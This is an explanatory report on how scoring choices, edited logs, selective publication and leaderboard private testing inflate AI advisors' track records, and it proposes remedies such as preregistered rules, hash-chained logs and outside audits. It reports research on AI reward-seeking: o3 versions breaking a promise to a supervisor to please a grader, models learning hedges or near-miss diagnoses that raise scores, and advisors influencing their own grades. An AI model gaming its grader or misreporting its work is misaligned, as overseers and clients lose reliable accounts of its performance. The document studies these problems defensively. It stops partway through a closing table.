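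The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that argument and held that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 then applies to the agency as well as the lender. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The law may change, since the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, would amend the GDPR.

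Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold and advice at one that weighs it against an applicant's income and history. A company that sells an AI advisor may therefore be unable to tell from its own records whether the advisor's scores are decisions.

The Dane County trial suggests being careful when judging how strongly someone relies on a score. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or its staff may be reaching the same conclusion from the same unpaid debts. The bank could find out by hiding the score from its staff in a random sample of applications. If they still refused 90% of the low-scoring applicants, the score would be changing few decisions. If they refused only 40%, the score would be causing more than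 half of the bank's current refusals of low-scoring applicants, and the agency's track record should include the harm to people it wrongly marked as bad risks.

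## How counting choices inflate apparent reliability

A company that wants one accuracy figure for its AI advisor has to choose a set of rules for counting hedges, conditions, revisions and referrals. The table shows how the example log scores under three such sets.

The strict rules count all 100 consultations and use the AI's first answers. They count a hedge as right if it leaned the right way, and count referrals and unmet conditions as failures. The middle rules leave out the 10 referrals and the 9 cases where the condition was not met. The flattering rules also excuse the two conditional cases in which the AI was wrong, use the last version of revised advice, and count every hedge as right.

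| Kind of response | Strict | Middle | Flattering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Hedged | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Conditional | 4 of 15 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Revised | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Referred to a human | 0 of 10 | Left out | Left out |
| Total | 49 of 100 | 49 of 81 | 64 of 79 |
| Accuracy | 49% | 60% | 81% |

Firm answers are right 70% of the time in every column, so the columns differ only in how they count the other 60 consultations. The AI's accuracy on those is 35% under the strict rules (21 of 60), 51% under the middle rules (21 of 41) and 92% under the flattering rules (36 of 39). If the last figure were accurate, the AI would be more reliable when it hedges or changes its mind than when it gives a firm answer.

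### How much each choice adds

The next table replaces the strict rules with the flattering ones, one change at a time. The last column shows how much each change would add to the strict figure if the company made only that change.

| Change | Right | Scored entries | Accuracy | Points added | Points added alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict rules | 49 | 100 | 49.0% | | |
| Leave out referrals | 49 | 90 | 54.4% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
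| Leave out unmet conditions | 49 | 81 | 60.5% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Excuse the two failed conditionals | 49 | 79 | 62.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Use last versions | 55 | 79 | 69.6% | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Count every hedge as right | 64 | 79 | 81.0% | 11.4 | 9.0 |

Together the five changes add 32 points, although their separate effects add up to only about 26. The combined effect is larger because leaving cases out shrinks the denominator, so each extra right answer counts for more. Treating the nine wrong leans as right adds 9 points when there are 100 entries and 11.4 when there are 79.

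The usual error bars would not warn a buyer about any of this. For 64 right answers out of 79, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{79}} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 points either way. The vendor could honestly report a range of 72% to 90%, which excludes both 49% and 60%. Collecting more data makes the problem worse. With 10,000 consultations in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 0.9 points, but the gap between the strict and flattering figures would still be 32.

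Counting rules can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival AI receives the same 100 questions and gets 57 of 81 right under the middle rules, or 70%, which is 10 points better than the AI in the log. If the rival's vendor publishes that 70% and the other vendor publishes 81% under different rules, most buyers will pick the worse advisor.

### When the stored record changes

These calculations all start from the same log, but that log can change after it is stored. Such a change is different from an AI openly revising its advice, and finance has a well-documented case of it.

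*Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' recommendations that Thomson Financial sold at the time. The copies were downloaded between 2000 and 2007, and any two should have agreed about the past dates they both covered. Instead, between 1.6% and 21.7% of matched entries differed from one copy to the next. Across all seven copies, 131,413 recommendations disappeared, 74,214 appeared, 23,838 lost the analyst's name and 15,828 changed their rating, for example from "buy" to "hold".

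Bold recommendations, those at least one notch away from the average of other analysts' recommendations, were overrepresented among the changed entries in every copy. Star analysts were overrepresented among the changes in the 2000 and 2001 copies, and less well-known analysts in the next three.

Losing entries at random doesn't bias a record. If the company in the example lost 10 of the 81 entries in its middle record at random, it would still expect a recorded accuracy of about 60%. If the 10 lost entries were all wrong answers, recorded accuracy would rise to 69% (49 of 71).

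Ljungqvist and colleagues treated a corrected version of the 2007 copy as the best available record of what analysts had said, and used it to see how the changes affected measured performance. Some errors had made the analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, stocks gained an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data. Downgraded stocks fell by 3.79% in the 2004 copy and 4.72% in the corrected data.

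Other errors made track records look more informative than they were. The researchers ranked analysts by their results in one half-year, then measured how far the top fifth beat the bottom fifth in the next half-year. Compared with the corrected data, the gap was 15.0% larger in the 2001 copy, 20.5% in the 2002 copy and 7.5% in the 2004 copy. An investor using those copies would have relied too heavily on an analyst's past success.

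Thomson blamed mistakes in handling the data. Brokers use different words for their ratings, and a table translated them into a common five-point scale. If a broker changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old wording in the table. The software could then no longer translate the broker's older "market perform" ratings, so it left them out. All 1,716 of one broker's older "market perform" ratings disappeared this way in September 2001 and returned in November 2002, apparently without notice to subscribers.

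Most of the changed ratings changed because some brokers that adopted a new rating scale asked Thomson to convert their old recommendations to it. The conversion makes a broker's history easier to read, but the database no longer shows the ratings investors saw at the time.

The researchers had to withdraw an early draft after Thomson gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. Thomson's account is plausible, since a company trying to flatter its analysts is unlikely to have lowered the measured returns on their upgrades. The recommendations later became much more stable. Between the 2008 and 2015 versions, 0.25% disappeared, 4.38% were new, and only 0.07% changed their rating, compared with 0.7% between 2003 and 2004 alone. Thomson's separate file of earnings forecasts was less stable. For the same years, analysts looked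 more accurate and less biased in the 2015 version than in the 2009 version.

An AI advisor's log could change in the same way if the vendor renamed the categories. Suppose the vendor decides that "probably sign" should have meant "no recommendation" and relabels the 20 hedged answers in the log. Accuracy under the middle rules rises from 60% to 62% (38 of 61), and nobody looking at the new log can tell that the company received 20 more pieces of advice than it shows.

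### Publishing the best of many

Even a complete and unaltered record misleads if it is the best of several and readers don't see the others. Suppose ten advisors each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Any one of them has a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 right. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1 - (1-0.058)^{10} \approx 45\%.$$

If 27 advisors guess independently, each with a 50% chance of being right on any question, the chance that at least one gets 14 or more of 20 questions right is about 80%. A vendor could then advertise an advisor with at least 70% accuracy, although it would get only half of the next 20 questions right on average. Cowles discounted his best forecaster's results for this reason, which he could do only because he knew how many forecasters he had started with.

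Mutual fund companies often keep that number private. In a practice called incubation, a company privately runs several new funds for a while, then opens only some of them to investors. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk and attracted more money when they opened. The higher returns then disappeared. The Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than \$2 billion into that fund, but its results after it opened were mediocre.

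Apart from luck, returns can fall because a subsidy ends. According to *Star Creation*, a law article on incubation, some companies subsidize funds during incubation but stop once they sell the funds to the public. The vendor of an AI advisor could similarly have experts check the advisor's answers during a pilot but not after the sale. The pilot's record would be accurate, but it would cover expert-checked answers that customers wouldn't get.

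Companies don't always release their best performers, though. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that the average incubated fund outperformed other funds by up to 3.41% a year, yet many of the released funds had underperformed in incubation. Companies tended to launch these weaker funds in categories that attract a lot of money. Incubated funds' records are therefore inflated on average, but a particular fund's record may not be.

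### Private tests on a leaderboard

AI developers have had a similar opportunity on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to score each model and rank it on a public leaderboard. Developers can also test unreleased models under made-up names.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on its image leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The developers could publish the best-scoring variant and withdraw the others without revealing their scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and also submits models to Arena.

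To see how much chance could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. But that noise makes publishing the best of many scores misleading. With these margins, about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

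Arena estimated a smaller gain, about 11 points for the best of 50 models after 3,000 votes. The estimates are compatible, because scores based on more votes vary less by chance. Arena's stronger objection was that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

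Arena also argued that the bias fades as people continue to vote after a model's release. Suppose a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then receives 9,000 more. If the score behaves roughly like an average of all the votes, only about 3 of the 11 points will remain. But a high ranking gets the most attention at launch, and many customers may have chosen a model before the score settles.

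Some of the gain from testing many variants is real. If the variant that scored 1097 was truly better than the one that scored 1059, releasing it gave users a better model, and Arena says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. But readers can't tell from one score how much of the winner's lead was luck.

Arena denied favouring large companies or keeping its policy secret. It said its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It also said it published a score only for the model a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the point, because a developer could submit dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

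Arena has since changed how it presents these scores. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release. The April 30, 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released. The model's score is "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, however many variants the developer tried. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

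The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and leave the scores of abandoned variants unpublished. A visitor can now see that a new score may be too high, but not whether the model was the best of 2 variants or of 40.

### How a score can shape the advice

Developers also use scores to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If the grader uses a counting rule that inflates scores, the model can learn to exploit it without being told to.

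Suppose a grader gives 1 point for right advice, −1 for wrong advice and 0 for advice it can't score. An AI is choosing how to phrase a recommendation that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Form of the advice | Grader's rule | Expected score |
|---|---|---:|
| Firm recommendation | Right or wrong | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Recommendation with a vague condition | Excuses every failure | 0.7 |
| Recommendation the AI can correct until the last day | Scores the last version, right 95% of the time | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 |
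| Hedge | Right whatever happens | 1.0 |

When the company has to sign, the firm recommendation is at least as useful to it as any of the other forms. Training on these scores would still favour hedges, vague conditions and late corrections over firm answers. The same could happen without reinforcement learning if a vendor tried several versions of its advisor and kept the one with the best track record.

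Developers can deliberately give models an incentive to decline when unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training models with a scoring rule equivalent to OpenAI's, which penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know". For medical diagnosis, it suggests making the penalty for a wrong answer 100 times the reward for a right one, so a model does best by declining unless it is about 99% sure. A model that did this perfectly would be right at least 99% of the time when it answered. It might answer very few questions, but a record that left out its refusals would show only its accuracy.

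Experiments on image captioning provide direct evidence that rewards affect hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained models to write long image descriptions and used another model to find errors in them. The grading model was told to treat hedging as an error when the image was clear. The researchers also reduced the reward for captions that used too many phrases like "possibly" or "might be". Without this extra penalty, the trained model used 1.75 such phrases per 100 words instead of 0.89.

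This comparison is between two trained models, so it shows that a penalty reduces hedging, but not that training had increased hedging. The same experiments give clearer evidence that models can raise a score by giving less information. When the grader gave each caption one overall score, training quickly shortened the captions. They contained fewer false claims but left out more of what was in the image.

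Itemising the errors didn't remove this trade-off. When the researchers increased the penalties for serious errors, false claims fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per image, while missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92. An advisor whose track record counted only false statements could improve that record in the same way, by leaving out warnings that might turn out to be wrong.

Partial credit can cause a related problem. *MedAction* (2026) describes training a model to diagnose patients and giving it some credit for diagnoses that resembled the correct one. The model soon settled on wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. It also learned to order tests with names similar to the appropriate ones, though doctors couldn't use them to answer the same medical question. A company that gave its advisor half credit for being roughly right might get more advice that resembles the correct answer but is wrong.

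Rewards can also make a model more definite. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded a model based on where it ranked the correct diagnosis, and a stricter setting made the model commit to the most likely diagnoses. A model's hedging may therefore reflect how it was rewarded as much as how uncertain it is.

### Models that reason about their graders

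In these experiments, a model could pick up a habit because the habit scored well, without any notion of a grader. Some models go further and act on what they believe the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

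To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the second copy's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, the first copy should break the promise more often.

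The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the choice was often explicit in the late version's written reasoning. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or developers on programming style, though the strength of this trend varied. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open OpenAI model with a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and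 the cheating copy's by 86.

This is strong evidence that training on scores can produce a model whose behaviour depends on its estimate of what the grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, since the o3 versions had no safety training. The researchers also didn't test hedging, vague conditions or late revisions, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that an advisor would use these tactics if it learned that they improved its track record. The captioning results support it for hedging, but for vague conditions and late revisions it rests only on the incentives and on what models have done with other kinds of score.

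If the inference is right, a company can't fix an inflated record just by recalculating it. In the example log, the company can still score the 20 hedges by how they leaned. But if the AI hedged because its training rewarded hedging, some of those 20 answers would otherwise have been firm, and the log doesn't show what those firm answers would have been.

### Honest choices and deception

A vendor can produce a flattering record without meaning to deceive. Three of the five changes that raised the AI's accuracy from 49% to 81% are reasonable in the right circumstances. Leaving out referrals and unmet conditions is fair if the vendor also reports how many cases it left out. Using the last version of each decision is fair if customers always wait for the AI to finish revising. These three changes alone give 55 right out of 81, or 68%, so a vendor could add 19 percentage points to the strict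 figure through reasonable choices.

The other 13 points are harder to defend. Counting every hedge as right gives the AI credit for nine that leaned the wrong way. Excusing the two failed conditionals could be fair if their conditions weren't met, but only if the vendor also checked that the conditions were met for the four successes.

Changing a counting rule isn't deceptive in itself either. In autumn 2026, Arena began scoring how reliably models use command-line tools by how often each command failed, and a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. The new rule changed many models' scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced the change and explained the reason for it, much as Intercom did when it changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate. A reader of either announcement could tell that a score had risen because of the new rule.

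Incubated funds show that a record can mislead even when every number in it is true. The fund did earn its 30%, but investors didn't know about the other funds the company had started alongside it. *Star Creation* calls the practice misleading because companies hide this selection, which makes luck look like skill.

Intent is harder to judge when the AI itself produces the flattering pattern, which the vendor might not know about. A captioning model that writes "possibly" more often may only have picked up a habit. The late version of o3 is closer to deliberate wrongdoing, since its reasoning often acknowledged that it was breaking a promise to improve its score.

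The vendor's conduct is easier to judge once it knows about the late corrections. Suppose it adopted last-version scoring in good faith and then learned that four of the AI's six corrections had arrived after the company acted. If the vendor kept advertising 81% as the accuracy of advice customers could have used, it would be deceiving them, even though neither the rule nor the log had changed.

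## Rules that make a track record harder to inflate

The vendor in the example log could try several sets of counting rules, find that one gives 49% and another 81%, and advertise the 81%. It couldn't do this if it had to choose its rules before anyone knew how the suppliers would perform.

### Choosing the rules in advance

Medical researchers make this kind of commitment when they register a trial. Before enrolling patients, they publish the main outcome they will use to judge the treatment, so readers can notice if they later switch to an outcome on which the treatment did better.

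When a vendor chooses its scoring rule matters even if every available rule is reasonable. Suppose the vendor in the example log may either report the AI's 70% accuracy on firm answers alone or add the 20 hedged answers, scored by lean. Adding them gives 65% if 11 lean the right way and 75% if 17 do. A vendor that chooses after seeing the results can report 70% in the first case and 75% in the second, while one that committed beforehand to scoring by lean must report 65% in the first case.

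*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what a company should specify before anyone checks a claim about its AI system: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In an invented example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its AI sends. The checkable version covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a policy that requires prior approval of the recipient and the attachment.

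A vendor that wants to advertise its advisor's accuracy could make an equally specific commitment. For example, it might promise to report how often version 4's first answers were right, across every supplier question clients asked between January and June. It would count a hedged answer as the recommendation it leaned toward, and count a supplier as good if the client's delivery records showed at least 95% of orders arriving on time over the following year.

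Keeping a commitment like this can mean giving up findings. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model judge several properties of the software that runs AI agents, and set a rule beforehand to rely on its judgments only if people agreed with at least 80% of those they checked. People agreed with 26 of 33 (79%), one short of the threshold, so the paper made no claims about the properties in that sample.

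A vendor can still commit to flattering rules, and Zhao's example shows how easily a precise claim becomes narrower than the original. Unless the register is public, a vendor can also register ten advisors and advertise the best. Some cases, such as the audit with one minor fault, will fall outside any list of rules. Dai and colleagues dated each change to their procedures and made it before the run it affected. A vendor could likewise date each new rule and apply it only to later advice. Hulbert's default rules for newsletters are also set in advance.

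### Keeping a log that nobody can rewrite

Fixed rules give little protection if someone can change the recorded advice, as happened to the analysts' ratings in Thomson's database. A company can store each piece of advice when it arrives, along with the time, the model version, the question, the documents the AI had seen and whatever prompted any revision.

A hash chain makes later edits visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it changes if the text does. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 13. A vendor that controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 12 onward, so a second party needs to keep a copy of a recent hash for comparison.

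A hash chain protects advice after it enters the log, but it can't show that the log was true or complete to begin with. Dai and colleagues made one coding tool omit an AI model's reply from its own log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. Omissions also happen unintentionally. In one set of runs, SWE-agent, a widely used tool, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, which left gaps in 19 of 28 logs.

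Careful reading is a poor way to find such changes. When one item was altered in each of 115 logs, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals.

A second log, kept outside the tool, worked much better. In one test, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a log that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

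An advisor's client is well placed to keep the second log, because it receives the advice in its own systems. Suppose the vendor's log shows 90 consultations, of which the AI got 60 right, while the client's shows 100. The AI's accuracy over all 100 is between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the ten missing cases it got right. Under the three verdicts Zhao proposes, the two logs support a claim of at least 55% accuracy, contradict a claim of at least 75%, and leave a claim of at least 65% undecidable until someone finds the missing advice.

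Complete logs cost money to store and may contain personal or confidential information. Zhao recommends that the second log hold only the fields needed for the check, and that the company limit who can access them and how long it keeps them. A company could delete the text of old advice and keep only its hash, but then nobody could score that advice again under different rules.

### The EU's logging duties

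The EU AI Act will require some of this record-keeping. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article doesn't require tamper-proof logs. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't explicitly require an advisor's log to include every version of its advice.

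Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A vendor that kept logs for only six months would delete the record of its advice on a two-year contract long before the contract ended.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An advisor that only helps companies choose suppliers probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

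*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors would be inadequate even where the logging duty applies, because they don't record how people and the AI divided the work. An advisor's log would need to show whether the decision-maker followed the advice. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several AI agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it.

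### Keeping the advisor away from its own grade

An advisor with a complete log can still influence its score if it helps to grade its own advice. For example, an AI that recommended a supplier might also summarise how the contract went, and the company might use that summary to decide whether the recommendation was right.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, analyses how to let advice influence a decision without letting it influence its own evaluation. In the paper's example, a company is moving an important software system and several providers offer plans. The process has four steps:

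1. The company turns each provider's free text into an official record of its claims, forecasts, assumptions and sources. Two reports with the same content should produce the same record, however persuasively one of them puts it.
2. The company chooses a provider and a plan. It can use all the advice, including the winner's.
3. It grades each provider on evidence that the provider's own report did not shape, such as hidden tests, later audits or the system's activity logs.
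4. It writes its explanation from the recorded decision and evidence, so that the explanation doesn't introduce a second, conflicting verdict.

In practice, some influence on the grade may remain. Della Penna proves that honest advice is still the advisor's best choice if

$$m > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

The reward for honest advice, $m$, is how much more the advisor expects to earn from honest advice than from any dishonest alternative when nothing distorts the grades. $D$ is the most the advisor could gain outside the score by steering the decision, such as a commission. $L$ measures how much the advisor's payment depends on the grade, and can be the gap between the highest and lowest payments. $\varepsilon$ is the most the advisor's report, or a bias in the grader, can shift the probability of any grade. The factor of 2 appears because this shift can both lower the payment for honest advice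 and raise the payment for dishonest advice.

Suppose an advisor earns \$100 if the company grades its advice as right and nothing otherwise, so $L = 100$. With clean grading, honest advice has a 75% chance of a good grade and the best dishonest advice has a 45% chance, so $m = 75 - 45 = 30$. A supplier would pay the advisor \$10 for steering the company toward that supplier, so $D = 10$.

If the advisor can shift the chance of a good grade by 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is $10 + 2 \times 100 \times 0.05 = 20$, which is less than 30, so honest advice earns more. With a shift of 12 points, the right-hand side is 34, and honest advice is no longer guaranteed to earn more. In the worst case, honest advice earns $75 - 12 = 63$ dollars and dishonest advice earns $45 + 12 + 10 = 67$.

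The company could respond by paying more for good grades or by auditing at random. In an audit, it bases the payment on clean evidence, however expensive that evidence is to collect.

| Possible shift in the grade | $D + 2L\varepsilon$, compared with $m = 30$ | Increase in payment needed | Share of cases to audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 20 | None | None |
| 12 points | 34 | More than 67% | More than 17% |
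| 16 points | 42 | No increase is enough | More than 37.5% |

Higher pay makes the supplier's \$10 less tempting, but it also raises the reward for manipulating the grade. Once $2L\varepsilon$ is larger than $m$, paying more only makes the problem worse. Audits still help because they reduce the advisor's influence over the grade, as long as the advisor can't predict or affect which cases the company will audit.

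When a company uses many advisors, it also matters whether it grades them separately. Suppose 21 advisors, each independently right 70% of the time, vote on whether to sign, and each earns a bonus if the majority is right. Voting honestly instead of against its own judgment raises an advisor's chance of the bonus by only about 1 percentage point, because one vote rarely changes the majority. If the bonus instead depends on agreeing with the majority of the other 20, voting honestly raises that chance by about 37 points. But this rule rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so advisors that share a mistake can still earn the bonus.

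All of this is theory, and Della Penna reports no experiments. The proofs concern what is in an advisor's interest, which a language model may not work out. The method doesn't stop advisors from colluding, or one vendor from posing as several. A biased or badly designed evaluation can still give the wrong grade. The method also doesn't show how a rejected supplier would have performed, so the company may still need to choose at random and divide each score by the probability of that choice, or handle the missing outcomes another way.

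The size of $\varepsilon$ is also difficult to know. A company can vary the advisor's report and see whether the grade changes, but this can only reveal influence, not rule it out. Using separate prompts for advice and grading doesn't guarantee independence, because both may go to the same model with the same biases. A more practical safeguard is for someone other than the vendor to grade each supplier from its delivery records without seeing the AI's recommendation.

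### Reporting several figures

No single percentage suits every buyer, so a useful report includes several. The table shows what such a report could look like for the example log. It leaves out the 10 referrals and the 9 unmet conditions, and scores each hedge by the way it leans. It again assumes that two of the AI's six corrections came before the company acted. It also assumes that the company followed the advice in 55 of the 81 scored cases.

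| Figure | Result | What it is useful for |
|---|---:|---|
| Coverage | 81 of 100 (81%) | How often the AI gives advice that someone can score |
| First-version accuracy | 49 of 81 (60%) | Relying on the AI's first answer |
| Accuracy when the company acted | 51 of 81 (63%) | Judging the advice the company could use |
| Last-version accuracy | 55 of 81 (68%) | Waiting until the AI has finished revising |
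| Accuracy of followed advice | 40 of 55 (73%) | Seeing how sound the advice was when the company accepted it |
| Accuracy of unfollowed advice | 11 of 26 (42%) | Seeing whether the company rejected the right advice |
| Range across reasonable rules | 49% to 68% | Seeing how much the counting rules matter |

The two rows on followed and unfollowed advice use the version of the advice in force when the company acted. The bottom of the range uses the first version of each piece of advice and counts referrals and unmet conditions as failures. The top uses the last version and leaves those cases out. A vendor that wants to advertise 81% would have to explain why its figure is 13 points above the top of the range.

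Comparing the AI's record with a policy of always signing would also help. If 58 of the 81 suppliers performed well, that policy would have been right 72% of the time, more often than the AI under any rule in the range. Zhao gives a real example, a set of rules for detecting AI agents with more permissions than they need. The rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on different data sources. Flagging every agent scored 0.601 overall and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources.

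Extra figures can also catch failures that the main one misses. Intercom's resolution rate counts many customers who leave silently as helped. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked the company to report how many of these customers open a new conversation within a chosen period. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. If 30 of 250 "resolved" customers came back within a week, a buyer would see a recontact rate of 12% next to the resolution rate, though some of the 30 might have had a new problem.

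The drawback is that a vendor can put its best figure in the headline and the rest in a footnote.

### Advertising rules and outside audits

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Marketing Rule requires registered investment advisers to show returns over one, five and ten years with equal prominence, so they can't advertise only their best year. Private funds are exempt from this requirement.

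The rule allows "extracted performance", the results of some of a portfolio's investments, but an adviser who shows these before fees must normally show them after fees too. Under the SEC's *Marketing Compliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), staff would not recommend action against an adviser who shows only the before-fee result, if the adviser:

- clearly labels it as before fees;
- also shows the whole portfolio's results before and after fees;
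- gives the whole portfolio's results at least equal prominence and makes them easy to compare;
- calculates them over a period that includes the whole period of the extract.

A similar rule would let AI vendors advertise 70% accuracy on firm answers if they showed their 60% accuracy on all scored advice just as prominently.

SEC staff also object when an adviser measures two returns from different starting points. Suppose a fund borrows \$100 to buy an investment and collects \$100 from its investors a year later to repay the loan. It sells the investment for \$121 a year after that. Ignoring interest and fees, the return is 10% a year from the purchase but 21% from the date the investors paid. The staff say a fund can't calculate its return before fees from the first date and its return after fees from the second. An AI vendor would make the same mistake if it compared its own last versions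 with a rival's first versions.

An adviser that advertises hypothetical performance, meaning results that no actual portfolio achieved, needs policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience. This requirement makes hypothetical results hard to advertise to the general public. The GIPS standards also keep theoretical returns separate from actual ones.

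The SEC staff's answers are guidance and have no legal force. A further update in January 2026 covered fees and paid testimonials, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Provides Additional Marketing Rule Flexibility With New FAQs* (2026).

In 2024, the SEC applied the rule to Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm that recommended investments through a chatbot on its online platform (Latham & Watkins, *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing*). The firm had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to PLANADVISER, it also claimed to have beaten International Monetary Fund forecasts by 34%, but didn't identify the forecast and couldn't substantiate the claim. Davis Polk (2024) notes that the firm had shown hypothetical performance to a mass audience. JD Supra's *SEC Marketing Rule* adds that it had misstated the time horizon and benchmark for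 its model portfolios. Global Predictions settled and paid a \$175,000 penalty.

The case shows that a regulator can punish the provider of an automated advisor for performance claims the provider can't support, even if nobody proves them false. Thomson Reuters reports that SEC examiners presume an adviser had no reasonable basis for a claim if it can't produce evidence for it. But the case didn't depend on how the firm counted hedged or revised advice, and the Marketing Rule doesn't cover a vendor whose AI recommends suppliers.

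Buyers of an AI advisor can require an outside audit in the contract. Zhao advises auditors to agree on the rule for reaching a verdict before they examine any records. They should also choose their sample from a record that the vendor doesn't control, because consultations missing from the vendor's log can't turn up in a sample of that log. If the vendor has left out 10% of consultations, a random sample of 50 from the client's records has a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing consultation, but the chance falls to 64% if the vendor has left out only 2%.

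### Whether strict scoring discourages caution

A serious objection to all these rules is that an advisor may protect its record by giving worse advice. It could leave out a useful caveat because it might make the answer harder to score, or decline the difficult questions a company most needs help with. In the image-captioning experiments, heavier penalties for serious errors led to fewer false claims but more missing facts. Della Penna also warns that turning free text into an official record can discard useful nuance.

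The scoring rule determines whether an AI can improve its score by dropping caveats. The table compares the 20 hedged answers in the example log with the same answers after the AI removes the doubts and recommends whatever it was leaning toward. The Brier loss is calculated as if the AI stated 60% confidence in each hedged answer and 100% in each firm one.

| Scoring rule | With the caveats | Without them |
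|---|---:|---:|
| Count every hedge as wrong | 0 of 20 right | 11 of 20 right |
| Score by lean | 11 of 20 right | 11 of 20 right |
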